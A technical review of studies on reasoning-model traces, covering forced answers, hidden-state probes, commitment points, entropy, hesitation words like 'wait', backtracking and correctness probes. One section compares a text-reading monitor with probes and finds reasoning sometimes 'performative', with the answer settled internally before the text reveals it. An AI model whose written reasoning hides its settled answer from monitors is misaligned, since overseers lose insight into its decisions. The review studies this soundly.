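A forced answer shows what the model could answer at a given point, but not whether someone reading the trace could tell. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared forced answers with two other methods on DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. All three methods predict the model's final answer from part of its trace, whether or not that answer is right.

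One of these methods is a probe on the hidden states. A simple probe that read one token at a time predicted R1's final answer only 32% of the time on four-option questions, hardly better than chance. Boppana and colleagues then trained an "attention probe", which learns how much weight to give each token so far and predicts from the weighted combination. Averaged over all positions in the trace, it was right 88% of the time. The hidden states therefore contain information about the coming answer, but only at some tokens.

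The researchers also trained the probe on random labels, and it did no better than chance. This control is weak because random labels contain nothing that could carry over to new questions. It is more reassuring that forced answers, which need no training, gave similar results on the two large models.

The other method is a monitor, a second language model that reads only the text. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash received the question and the trace so far, then named the option the reasoning model was heading for or replied "N/A". Its instructions were not to solve the question itself and to prefer "N/A" to an early guess. These instructions probably make the monitor somewhat slow to name an option, which would account for part of any gap between it and the probe.

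Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the probe and the forced answer already match the final answer but the monitor can't yet identify it. Goodfire, the company where most of them work, adds in its web summary, *Reasoning Theater*, that the word isn't meant to suggest deception.

### Easy recall and hard science

The easy questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a large set of mostly recall-based exam questions in 57 subjects, and the hard ones came from GPQA. On the easy questions, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the trace, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. In 215 of 522 R1 traces, the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90% at the first step and never fell below that. In one of these traces, R1 was asked what people meant by "New World Order". It wrote that it needed to recall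 the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence didn't change.

On the hard questions, the accuracy of all three methods started near chance and rose gradually. For R1, the three rose together, so the answer became predictable from the text about as fast as from the hidden states.

Boppana and colleagues measure this by comparing slopes. They plot each method's accuracy against the position in the trace, fit a smooth curve, and take the difference in slope between the probe and the monitor in every 5% slice:

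$$\text{gap} = \text{average of } \left|\, s_{\text{probe}} - s_{\text{monitor}} \right|$$

They compute the same figure for forced answers.

| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, easy | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, hard | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, easy | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, hard | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The gap measures the difference in how fast the two accuracy curves rise, not in how high they are. Suppose the probe's accuracy climbs evenly from 0.85 to 0.95 over the trace and the monitor's from 0.35 to 0.95. The slopes are 0.10 and 0.60 per trace, so the gap is 0.50. If the monitor climbed only from 0.35 to 0.45, it would stay far behind the probe, but the slopes would match and the gap would be 0. R1's gap of 0.012 on hard questions therefore means that accuracy from the text and accuracy from the hidden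 states rose at nearly the same rate, although the probe and the forced answers were still somewhat ahead.

For GPT-OSS-120B, the gap on hard questions is about half the gap on easy ones, so the claim that hard questions bring out genuine reasoning fits R1 much better. A poor probe could explain part of this. The researchers trained their probes on the easy questions and applied them unchanged to the hard ones, where the GPT-OSS probe was right only 51% of the time and the R1 probe 68%. But the forced answers, which don't use a probe, show the same pattern.

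Easy and hard questions also differ in kind, since the easy ones mostly need recall and the hard ones need several steps. Comparing models on the same easy questions helps separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of question type. For the smallest distilled version of R1, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. For the full R1, it was accurate almost immediately. So the answer becomes readable later for the model that finds the questions harder.

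### One sentence carries the jump

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut traces after every sentence and recorded how probable the model found its forced answer. They call the sentence with the largest rise in confidence the commitment boundary:

$$i^* = \underset{i}{\arg\max}\,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

where $p_i$ is the confidence after sentence $i$. Every trace has a largest rise, so this definition would find a boundary even in a trace whose confidence grew evenly. The evidence that the change is sudden comes from comparing jumps. In 3,119 traces by GPT-OSS-20B on MATH problems, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

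The tests covered three open models on mathematics, logic puzzles and GPQA. The boundary came after 13 to 23% of the trace for Google's Gemma 4 and after 43 to 68% for GPT-OSS-20B, depending on the benchmark. Beyond that point, confidence stayed above the midpoint between its level without thinking and its level after the full trace.

These figures come from a selected set of traces. Scalena and colleagues dropped every trace where the model answered correctly without thinking or where thinking raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. They also dropped traces in which a different answer began with the same token as the final one, as 420 and 49 can both begin with "4", because the confidence measure couldn't distinguish the two. Shared first tokens affected 9% of traces overall but 57% of Gemma's on the 2025 AIME. In the remaining traces, thinking clearly helped and the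 final answer was right, so the study can't show how models settle on wrong answers.

*Concise-9B* forced an answer every 2,048 tokens and found that 65 to 67% of the thinking in correct traces came after the answer had settled. In wrong traces the share was 59%, so when an answer stops changing, that is only weak evidence that it's right.

To test whether the text after the boundary matters, Scalena and colleagues corrupted numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's traces on the 2025 AIME, shifting each chosen number by 1 to 5. They either cut the trace at the boundary and corrupted the part before it, or kept the whole trace and corrupted only the part after it. Then they forced the model to answer. With 20% of the numbers corrupted, the model kept its original answer in 61% of runs when the corruption came before the boundary and in 95% when it came after. With 50% corrupted, the rates were 27% and 72%.

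The comparison between the two conditions is uneven. When the damage comes after the boundary, the model still has the intact reasoning that led to its answer and can take the answer from it. When the damage comes before the boundary, there is no later text and the model can't continue thinking, so it has no chance to detect the corrupted numbers. The experiment shows that the early part of the trace contains what the model needs to answer, but not whether later checks would have caught an error. Heavy corruption after the boundary still changed 28% of answers, so the model does use that text.

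Before the boundary, the model often gave other answers with some confidence. In GPT-OSS-20B's traces on MATH, the median length was 252 tokens when no such intermediate answer appeared and 893 when four or more did. The model may think for longer when it has more rival answers to sort out, but the comparison pools different problems, and a longer trace also offers more cuts at which another answer could turn up. Separate attempts at the same problem mostly passed through the same intermediate answers, which suggests these depend heavily on the problem.

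### Two phases of entropy

Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tracked the entropy of the forced answer instead of its probability. They used 100 problems in mathematics, science, coding and logic, and lined up the traces at the step where entropy fell most steeply. On the average curve, entropy stays high, drops abruptly, and then stays low. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, forced answers were right less than 20% of the time before the drop and more than 60% of the time after it.

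Aligning traces at their steepest fall would produce a sharp drop in the average even if each trace only fluctuated at random, because their biggest drops would all land at the same place. The jump in accuracy is harder to explain that way, so the two phases are probably real, but the sharpness of the curve comes partly from the alignment method.

The table shows how far through the trace the drop came.

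| Model | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-7B | 33.9% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 31.0% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.0% | 52.0% |

Traces in which the drop came earlier were also more often correct, with correlations between −0.26 and −0.45.

### Difficulty or model family?

Boppana and colleagues conclude that performative reasoning depends on task difficulty. Xu and colleagues also find that difficulty governs when the answer settles. Scalena and colleagues instead find that the model family has a stronger effect than difficulty.

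Much of the disagreement seems to come from the choice of models and problems. The three models in the entropy study are closely related, since R1-Distill-7B is itself a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's traces. The drop differs by at most about 4 points between models at either level of difficulty, but by 22 or more between easy and hard problems. A study of such similar models is unlikely to find an effect of model family.

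Scalena and colleagues did compare different model families, and even the closest figures for Gemma and GPT-OSS-20B are 20 points apart. But they had removed every problem that the model could answer without thinking, which hides much of the effect of difficulty. The answers to those problems are settled from the start, and Boppana and colleagues found the largest gaps on them. Even so, the boundary for GPT-OSS-20B varied by 25 points between benchmarks, about as much as the effect of difficulty in the entropy study. Model family and difficulty probably both matter, and no study here varies them together over the full range.

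A longer trace can also settle proportionally later and still have more text after that point. Suppose an easy trace of 3,000 tokens settles a third of the way through and a hard one of 12,000 tokens settles at 55%. The easy trace has 2,000 tokens left and the hard one has 5,400. The longest stretches of extra thinking may therefore come on hard questions, even if easy questions have a larger percentage of it.

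### Proposing the same answer again

Repeated answer proposals appear in the text, so they can be counted without forcing the model to answer. Most of the traces that Cheng and colleagues examined contained one distinct answer, which the model proposed five to nine times on average. Traces with two distinct answers contained 11 to 17 proposals, and those with three or more contained 17 to 27.

Changing the answer therefore goes with much more proposing, as we would expect if a change made the model less sure. But harder problems could cause both. Cheng and colleagues also excluded traces that did not finish within 32,768 tokens, and some of those may have been the ones in which the model wavered most.

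*First Try Matters* (2025) examines what happens after the first candidate answer in eight models. More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, whether it was right or wrong. In most cases, fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The models also reflected more on easier problems, in line with the earlier finding that reasoning models re-solve easy MATH problems more often than hard ones.

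### Is the rest of the trace wasted?

Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Stop Without Learning to Stop*, measured how much a model writes after it becomes confident in its answer. They used 480 traces by Nemotron-Nano-8B, a small open reasoning model, on the 2024 AIME and forced an answer just before every "Wait". After answer confidence first reached 0.95, the model wrote a median of 1,766 more tokens, and many traces continued for more than 10,000.

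The researchers checked only points where the model was about to write "Wait", so the model always continued past them. The figure of 1,766 therefore excludes traces that stopped on reaching a confident answer, and may overstate how much the model usually writes after becoming confident. Still, the model often kept thinking when its confidence in the forced answer was already high.

They also measured how much the extra thinking changed accuracy by comparing the final answer with the forced one. The average gain was large when confidence was low and small when it was high. At the first section's penalty of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ per token, 1,766 tokens are equivalent to losing 3.5 percentage points of accuracy, so the extra thinking would need a net gain of about one correct answer in every 28 traces to be worthwhile. It probably doesn't achieve that when the model is already confident. At a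 tenth of that penalty, one in every 283 traces would be enough, which a few careful checks might well achieve.

When training doesn't penalize tokens, as with DeepSeek-R1, any check that corrects more answers than it spoils is worth making. In its web summary, Goodfire accepts that a model may be rational to keep reasoning while confident if only accuracy counts. Scalena and colleagues likewise warn against calling the later tokens useless, since they might serve purposes that forcing an answer can't reveal, such as supporting follow-up questions.

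The model can also be unsure of a forced answer that stays the same. In the invented trace above, the forced answer is 47 at steps 5 and 6, but the model gives it a probability of only 0.45 to 0.50. If we checked only whether the answer had stopped changing, we would count it as settled while the model still had good reason to continue. Requiring high confidence as well removes such cases. But Ballon and colleagues found that confidence rose along the trace for wrong answers as well as right ones, and that on 7 to 11% of GPQA questions the models were right without thinking and wrong after the full trace.

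Asking a model for its answer partway through may change what it would have concluded. In distilled R1 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, Boppana and colleagues found that forced answers predicted the final answer less well in the second half of the trace, even though the probe predicted it well by the end. They suggest that a forced answer may follow whatever calculation the model is in the middle of. A model interrupted while testing a rival option may give that option.

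Researchers find the settled point by looking at the whole trace, but the model has only the text so far, which can't guarantee that its next check will confirm the answer. Resampling continuations from the apparent settled point would show how often the answer still changes. But if it changes 2% of the time, it takes about 150 continuations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one change.

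## Whether hesitation and self-correction come when the model is unsure

Much of the text a model writes after settling on an answer reads like doubt. The model writes "wait", rechecks a step and returns to the same answer. If doubt causes this, it should happen less often when the model is sure, but if it is a habit, it should happen about equally often whether or not the model is sure.

Researchers test whether a model backtracks more in responses where it is less confident, and whether individual backtracking steps occur close to changes in confidence. A model could do the first without the second, for example by scattering "wait" at random through its answers to every question that looks hard.

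### What counts as backtracking

The simplest way to detect hesitation is to search for a list of words. Scalena and colleagues count a sentence as hesitant if its first three words include a marker such as "wait", "but", "check" or "let's". They ignore later words because one like "actually" often has nothing to do with reconsidering when it appears mid-sentence. This count is easy to repeat, but it treats "But 15 is odd" as a retraction and misses retractions that are worded differently. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, used GPT-5 to find where four reasoning models expressed doubt about their own work. "Wait" appeared in 73.0% of these passages, "maybe" in 32.9% and "hmm" in 8.3%, so a search for "wait" alone would miss more than a quarter of them.

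The alternative is to have a second model read the trace. Boppana and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to list the paragraphs where the reasoning model corrects earlier work (backtracking), questions it (reconsideration) or has a new insight that changes its direction (realization). They told it to be conservative and flag only genuine changes of course. It should therefore not count a "wait" that opens a routine recheck, even though that is the kind of "wait" a habit would produce.

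A judge can also give a score instead of a yes or no. In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) had Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, label every line of its own traces and rate from 0 to 100 how confident it was that the line was a backtrack. In one trace, the model concludes that an equation has no solution, notices that this contradicts a theorem and starts to doubt its first steps. Four lines in a row score 60, 60, 70 and 60, and the next scores 40, so a threshold of 50 gives four backtracks. They had no human labels to check the scores against, and the scores depend heavily on the judge. A newer Qwen model put most lines near the two ends of the scale, so the same threshold means something different for each judge.

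### Confident responses change course half as often

Boppana and colleagues tested whole responses to the easy exam questions from the previous section. Their high-confidence group contains the responses in which the probe stayed at 90% or above throughout, which are the 215 from R1 and 124 of 514 from GPT-OSS-120B. The table gives flagged steps per 1,000 steps.

| Type of step | R1, high confidence | R1, other responses | GPT-OSS, high confidence | GPT-OSS, other responses |
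|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | 15 | 33 | 43 | 68 |
| Realization | 4 | 9 | 2 | 12 |
| Backtracking | 1 | 3 | 7 | 16 |
| All | 20 | 45 | 53 | 96 |

In both models, changes of course were about twice as frequent when the probe was not confident throughout, which is evidence against pure habit. But the paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that these steps occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's belief. R1's overall rate of 38 per 1,000 steps implies that high-confidence responses contained about 28% of its steps and 15% of its changes of course, compared with the 28% expected if changes of course were unrelated to confidence. That is a real difference, but it is far from "almost exclusively". The group of responses where the probe was not confident throughout is also much broader than the abstract suggests, since it includes responses in which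 the probe starts at 85% and climbs smoothly to 99%.

The rates also can't be used to compare uncertainty across models. GPT-OSS changed course more often when the probe was confident (53) than R1 did when the probe was not (45).

Some of the difference comes from how the responses are grouped. If a reconsideration lowers the probe's confidence to 88% for a single step, the whole response drops out of the high-confidence group, along with the reconsideration. Long responses also have more steps at which the probe's confidence can dip. Sorting responses by the probe's confidence at the first step, and then counting what happens afterwards, would avoid both problems.

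Easier questions could explain the rest, because Boppana and colleagues adjusted for the number of steps but not for the question. When R1 can recall a historical term, the probe's confidence is high and there is little to reconsider. A question that needs a calculation gives the model both more room for doubt and more steps to revise. Doubt may cause the reconsideration, but the model may also have learned to write "hmm" in calculations and not in recall questions. Several responses to the same question would help to separate these explanations, but this comparison has about one per question.

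### Looking for the moment

A link between uncertainty and changes of course is harder to show at single moments. Boppana and colleagues defined a belief shift as a 20% change in the probe's leading answer between consecutive steps. They tested whether a change of course was more likely in the ten steps after a shift than in ten-step windows without a shift, and whether a shift was more likely after a change of course.

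For R1, reconsiderations were twice as common after a shift on the easy questions, but not on the hard science questions of GPQA. They did not predict later shifts in either set. For GPT-OSS, the researchers report in their main text that the order reverses, with reconsiderations tending to come before shifts. The results in their appendix are more mixed. On the easy questions, 59% of the windows after a shift contained a reconsideration, compared with 35% of windows without a shift, but there were also signs that reconsiderations came first. On the hard questions, reconsiderations were less likely after a shift. Changing the window or the threshold altered the results substantially, and the researchers conclude that there is no consistent relationship in time.

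Even the positive result for R1 may not show that reconsiderations are timed to the probe's shifts, because some responses may have more of both. In a hypothetical unsure response, the probe shifts often and 10% of the steps are reconsiderations, scattered at random, so a ten-step window has a 65% chance of containing one. In a hypothetical sure response, the probe never shifts and 2% of the steps are reconsiderations, so the chance is 18%. Every window after a shift comes from the unsure response, while windows without a shift come from both, so reconsiderations look more common after shifts even though their timing is random. Comparing windows within the same response would remove this effect.

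The definition of a shift also treats a rise from 60% to 80% the same as a fall from 80% to 60%, but only the fall should make a model hesitate.

In some individual traces, text and belief clearly change together. In one, R1 was asked what Python 3 prints for a line of code written in the style of Python 2. R1 first favored the Python 2 answer, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90%. At step 38, R1 considered the difference between the versions and corrected itself, and the probe's answer changed at about the same time. Such cases show that genuine corrections occur, but not how common they are.

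### Before and after the answer settles

Comparing a trace before and after its settled point is a cleaner test, because a model should have less reason to hesitate after that point. Scalena and colleagues found similar shares of hesitant sentences before and after it in GPT-OSS-20B, Gemma 4 and Qwen3-14B, on two sets of mathematics problems and GPQA. "Wait" and "but" were among the most frequent markers on both sides, and no marker became consistently rarer or more common across the three models. "Let's" was slightly more common before the settled point in two of them.

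This is roughly what we would expect if hesitation were a habit, although the same "wait" may begin a real correction before the model settles on an answer and a routine recheck afterward.

Cheng and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. They found a weak link between a model's reported confidence when it proposes an answer and whether it stops there. If the model kept checking because it was unsure, the link should be stronger.

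The findings from whole responses and at the settled point may not conflict, because Boppana and colleagues counted only what their judge took to be a change of course, while Scalena and colleagues counted every hesitant opening. Changes of course may follow the model's uncertainty while the routine "wait" does not. To test this, researchers would have to apply both ways of counting to the same traces.

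### An open next word is not an open answer

Hesitation words do tend to appear where next-token entropy is high, but uncertainty about the next word need not be doubt about the answer. Splitting the entropy into two parts separates them:

$$H(W) = I(W;Y) + H(W \mid Y)$$

Here $W$ is the next word and $Y$ is the answer the model will eventually give. The first term on the right, the mutual information, is how much the next word reveals about that answer. The second is openness in wording that makes no difference to it. Two invented cases show how far apart they can be:

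| Situation | Next words | Entropy (bits) | About the answer | Wording only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model has written "the answer is 47", and every continuation ends at 47 | "So" 0.30, "Wait" 0.25, "Let" 0.25, end of thinking 0.20 | 1.99 | 0 | 1.99 |
| The model must choose an operation, and each gives a different answer | "add" 0.5, "multiply" 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The first case has twice the entropy of the second and no uncertainty about the answer at all.

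Hesitation can grow for reasons unrelated to the question. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models before and after quantization, a common way to save memory by storing a model's weights with fewer bits. In the worst case, a distilled R1 model with 1.5 billion parameters, 3-bit storage cut accuracy on 500 MATH problems from 85.6% to 47.0% and increased the average trace from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens. Larger models degraded much less.

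GPT-5 sorted the wrong answers by cause. In 19 of its 72 errors, the original model had reached the right answer and then abandoned it. The compressed model did this in 139 of its 265 errors.

To see where compression did its damage, Lotfi and colleagues ran both versions on identical text and measured how far their next-word probabilities differed at each position:

$$D_t = \sum_{v} p_t(v)\,\log \frac{p_t(v)}{q_t(v)}$$

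Here $p_t(v)$ is the probability the original model gives to word $v$ at position $t$, and $q_t(v)$ is the compressed model's. The words with the largest average difference included "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", and those with the smallest were mathematical symbols and formatting. The difference had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the original model's next-token entropy. Hesitation words were also two to four times as likely to be among the top 20 candidates where entropy was high.

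The researchers attribute this to noise from compression, which matters most where the choice is close. If "So" has a probability of 0.40 and "Wait" 0.35, a small disturbance can put "Wait" ahead, but it would not displace a digit with a probability of 0.999. Part of the 0.92 is unavoidable, because two distributions that both put nearly all their probability on the same word can hardly differ.

On this account, rounding errors in the compressed model's weights make it write "wait" more often. But it is also worse than the original, so it may have good reason to be less sure of its answers. Lotfi and colleagues did not measure its confidence. Forcing both versions to answer at the same points in the same text would show whether the extra hesitation comes with lower confidence.

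### Which backtracking goes with wrong answers

Hesitation could track errors even if it doesn't track the model's confidence. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi looked for this pattern in 6,000 Qwen3-8B traces, 100 for each of the 60 problems in the 2024 and 2025 AIME. They grouped backtracks into a burst when each was at most 500 words from the next, and counted the bursts with at least two backtracks. The table's fourth row is approximate because it divides the average number of bursts by the median length. The second and last rows give ranges because the researchers used two thresholds, 50 and 60.

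| | 2024, right | 2024, wrong | 2025, right | 2025, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median length in words | 5,752 | 14,898 | 6,385 | 14,627 |
| Traces with any backtrack | 77–80% | 98–99% | 81–84% | 98–99% |
| Bursts per trace | 1.21 | 3.99 | 1.42 | 3.36 |
| Bursts per 1,000 words | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Backtracking lines in the last twentieth of the trace | 1.6–1.7% | 9.5–9.9% | 1.0–1.2% | 5.0–5.3% |

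Backtracking doesn't by itself indicate failure, since at least three quarters of the right traces contain some. Wrong traces have about three times as many bursts, but they are also more than twice as long, and the difference per word nearly disappears. The last row is the strongest result because it measures the share of lines, which length can't inflate. Near the end, wrong traces still backtrack about five times as often as right ones.

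The researchers also report that the first backtrack comes earlier in right traces than in wrong ones, at about 2,500 words against 3,500 in 2024, and conclude that early repair is often healthy. Relative to trace length, however, the first backtrack comes later in right traces. It comes a little over 40% of the way through a typical right trace and less than a quarter of the way through a typical wrong one.

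Late bursts may result from failing to find an answer, because a model that never settles on one doesn't end by writing up its result. The main comparisons also pool all the problems, so the wrong traces come disproportionately from the hardest ones. Bursts were no better than length as a warning sign of a wrong answer. Discarding every 2024 trace over 10,000 words removed 38.6% of the traces, and 82.9% of the remaining ones were right. A filter based on bursts removed 47.4%, and 77.8% of the remaining ones were right.

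*Characterizing Backtracking in CoT through Internal Probes and Surface-Level Features* (CoT, or chain of thought, is another name for the trace) also finds that backtracking comes in clusters. Only 3 to 10% of the pieces of a trace backtrack, but a piece is much more likely to do so when its neighbors do. Surface features of the text predicted backtracking with an AUROC of up to 0.80. Probes on hidden states did better, including at predicting whether the next piece, not yet written, would backtrack. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary pieces, the probes caught up to 47% of the backtracks. If 5% of pieces backtrack, at best about a third of the flags would be correct.

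So the hidden states contain some information that predicts backtracking and that the text lacks. This is evidence against the idea that a model merely reacts to the last few words. But that information may not be uncertainty, because a probe could just as well have learned to recognize a kind of passage in which the model usually backtracks.

Kim and colleagues asked more directly whether models' doubts coincide with their mistakes. They distinguish reactive corrections, which follow a visible error such as a contradiction, from proactive ones, which occur when nothing has visibly gone wrong. Training for reasoning greatly increases both. Six models without it produced fewer than 50 successful self-corrections each in 4,800 attempts, nearly all reactive. Four reasoning models produced between 622 and 755 each, of which 22 to 35% were proactive.

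GPT-5 judged that on average only 24.4% of these proactive doubts were about reasoning that was wrong, ranging from 15.8% for Qwen3-14B to 37.3% for the 7-billion-parameter distilled R1. The share was lower for the larger model in each family because a better model makes fewer mistakes that it could doubt.

To interpret the 24% figure, we also need to know how often the reasoning is wrong where the model expresses no doubt, which the figure does not include. If that rate is 5%, doubt is a useful sign of an error, and if it is also 24%, doubt is unrelated to errors. Checking can be worthwhile even if three in four doubts are unfounded. At the penalty used in earlier sections, a 300-token check is equivalent to losing 0.6 percentage points of accuracy. If the check fixed one in ten of the errors, it would gain 2.4 points, provided it rarely spoiled a right answer.

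According to Kim and colleagues, *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* by d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) finds that markers such as "wait" appear where next-token entropy is high and are only weakly related to gains in performance.

### Does a model have to write its doubt down?

Kim and colleagues nevertheless argue that expressions of doubt are essential to good reasoning. They say that models without reasoning training often drift away from the right answer through steps that each look fine, so no contradiction arises to trigger a correction. The model may contain some internal sign that its work is unreliable, but in their view this sign has no effect until the model puts it into words, since later text depends only on earlier text. Once the model has written "Wait, is that correct?", it can act on that doubt.

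They support this with a proof. Let $H_0$ be the entropy of the model's answer distribution at the start and $\eta$ a low level at which the answer counts as nearly certain. Suppose that above that level the model writes a word of doubt with probability at least $\rho$ at each token, and that each such word lowers the entropy by at least $\delta$. Then the expected number of tokens until the entropy reaches $\eta$ is at most

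$$\frac{H_0 - \eta}{\rho\,\delta}$$

With $H_0 = 2$ bits, $\eta = 0.2$, $\rho = 0.02$ and $\delta = 0.3$, the bound is 300 tokens.

The proof is weaker than it seems because it assumes that every expression of doubt makes the model surer, which is most of what had to be proved. An entropy near zero means only that the model is sure of its answer, so a model that becomes confident in a wrong answer also satisfies the theorem.

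Doubt can also affect what a model writes without being put into words. If the model writes "wait" because of an internal sign of trouble, that sign has already influenced the text. These models also compute each new word from stored hidden states of the earlier ones, so doubt can carry forward without appearing in the text. Writing "wait" still plausibly makes a check more likely, because the word usually comes before a check in the text that models learn from.

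Kim and colleagues' experiments support the modest version. They took wrong solutions by two Qwen3 base models, cut them at 20, 50, 80 or 90% of their length, inserted a sentence such as "Hmm, I'm not sure this is right", and let the model continue. With these cues, which did not mention where the error was, the models corrected around 15% of the wrong solutions. Without a cue, they corrected fewer, and almost none when the cut came at 90%. However, the researchers inserted cues only into solutions they knew to be wrong. They did not report how often a cue makes a correct solution wrong, or whether a neutral sentence would also have helped. And because they chose where to insert the cue, the experiment can't show that models express doubt where they are unsure.

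They also trained five models not to express uncertainty. They told each model to solve problems without voicing any, then fine-tuned it on 800 of the correct solutions it produced. The table shows how many of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME each model solved.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B base | 5 | 1 |
| Qwen3-14B base | 5 | 3 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 15 | 9 |
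| R1-Distill-32B | 24 | 13 |

The drop for the two reasoning models is too large to be due to chance alone. But the training examples were problems that the model could solve without hesitating, so they were probably easier than AIME problems and had shorter solutions. The model may have learned to write shorter solutions as well as to sound sure.

Training models to hesitate more also worked for some of them. A public set of 800 traces, in which "wait" appears an average of 77 times per trace, raised the AIME scores of three Qwen models by a factor of up to 2.6 but made several others worse. Kim and colleagues conclude that expressing uncertainty is a linguistic habit that a model can pick up quickly. If so, the amount of hesitation in a trace depends heavily on the model's training examples, so comparing it between models reveals little about which is less sure.

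Two experiments on the distilled 14-billion-parameter R1 seem to give conflicting results about whether hesitation words are useful. When Kim and colleagues blocked nine of them, accuracy fell by around 10%, although the model sometimes expressed doubt in other ways. Lotfi and colleagues instead made 50 such words less likely by subtracting a penalty from their scores. The uncompressed model's traces became 8.5% shorter, and its average accuracy rose from 70.7% to 74.1%. They report only the best of several penalties, which makes the result look better than it otherwise would, but there is no sign of a large loss in accuracy.

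The strength of the intervention may explain the difference. A penalty of 1 lowers the probability of a strongly favored "wait" from 90% to 77%, and of a marginal one from 30% to 14%. A light penalty therefore leaves most of the strongly favored hesitations in place and removes many of the marginal ones, while a ban removes both. If the strongly favored hesitations account for most of the corrected errors, the two results are consistent. Neither group has tested this by sorting hesitations by probability and checking how often each kind fixes an error.

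## Reading correctness from hidden states, and checking for difficulty

Hesitation words are at best a rough sign that a model's current answer is wrong, but its hidden states may contain a better sign. If they do, a reasoning model has a reliable basis for deciding when to check its work, and we have to explain why it rechecks so many answers that are already right. Otherwise, we should expect it to hesitate in the wrong places.

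Several groups have trained probes that predict from hidden states whether an answer is right, often with AUROCs above 0.8. But a probe can score that high by picking out the problems the model usually solves, without any information about how the current attempt is going.

### Training a correctness probe

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, probed six open models, five distilled versions of R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. They used three sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K, MATH and AIME) and a set of logic puzzles called KnowLogic. For each model and dataset, they followed the same steps:

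1. They had the model solve each problem and split the trace into paragraphs.
2. They started a new chunk at every paragraph that contained a phrase such as "wait", "alternatively" or "double-check", so that each chunk held one line of reasoning.
3. Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, found the answer that each chunk reached and marked it right or wrong against the answer key. Chunks without an answer joined a neighbor that had one.
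4. They recorded the hidden state in the model's last layer at the last token of each chunk.
5. They trained a small classifier to predict the mark from that hidden state.

If each step of the invented divisibility trace from the first section were its own paragraph, the trace would split into two chunks, one ending at 53 (wrong) and one ending at 47 (right). The later checks would all fall into the second chunk, because "hmm" and "but" are not on the list of phrases.

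Each probe could have one hidden layer or none. In 15 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, the best settings found had no hidden layer, so the probe was a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. These probes predict whether an answer is right, whereas the probes of Boppana and colleagues predicted which answer the model would give.

### Accuracy, calibration and transfer

When Zhang and colleagues tested probes on the same kind of problem the probes were trained on, nearly all AUROCs were above 0.7. The probe for the 32-billion-parameter distilled R1 scored above 0.9 on AIME, though that test had only 104 answers from 25 problems.

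To check the probabilities themselves, they used the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by predicted probability and averages the gap between prediction and outcome:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\,\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\,\right|$$

Here $n_b$ of the $N$ answers fall into bin $b$, $\text{acc}_b$ is the share of them that are right, and $\text{conf}_b$ is their average predicted probability. Suppose a probe assigns a probability of 0.9 to 60 answers, 51 of which are right, and a probability of 0.5 to 40 answers, 24 of which are right. The gaps are 0.05 and 0.10, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. Across the 24 combinations, the ECE ranged from 0.01 to 0.14 and was below 0.10 in 18 of them.

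Plain accuracy is less informative here because right and wrong answers are rarely balanced. The probe for QwQ-32B on GSM8K was 83% accurate, but it accepted most of the wrong answers along with nearly all the right ones. The probe for the 8-billion-parameter distilled Llama model was 85% accurate on AIME. Its precision and recall imply that about 12% of the answers in that test were right, so calling every answer wrong would have been about 88% accurate.

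The researchers also moved probes between datasets. The table gives AUROCs for the same Llama model.

| Training set | Tested on GSM8K | Tested on MATH | Tested on AIME | Tested on KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

Probes transferred well between GSM8K and MATH, but the probes trained on them did poorly on logic puzzles. The probabilities transferred much worse than the rankings. On AIME, the three transferred probes had an ECE between 0.25 and 0.31, probably because far fewer answers were correct there than in their training sets. A predicted probability of 0.8 can therefore correspond to a quite different accuracy on a harder dataset.

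### Before the answer is on the page

Zhang and colleagues then tested how early a probe can predict whether an answer will be right. Using the same Llama model on MATH, they predicted the correctness of the next answer from the hidden state at the end of each paragraph. Accuracy peaked at 79%, and was 14 points lower a tenth of the way through the chunk, 10 points lower halfway through, and 5 points lower at the 95% mark. About 77% of this model's answers in the training set were right, so accuracies in this range are hard to interpret, but the AUROC also rose as the answer approached.

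A probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model from the same family, did much worse. The researchers suggest that training on long traces strengthens the signal. But some of the difference may come from the amount of probe training data. The chat model gives only one answer per problem, so its probe had at most 1,000 training examples, while the reasoning model's probe had about 6,300.

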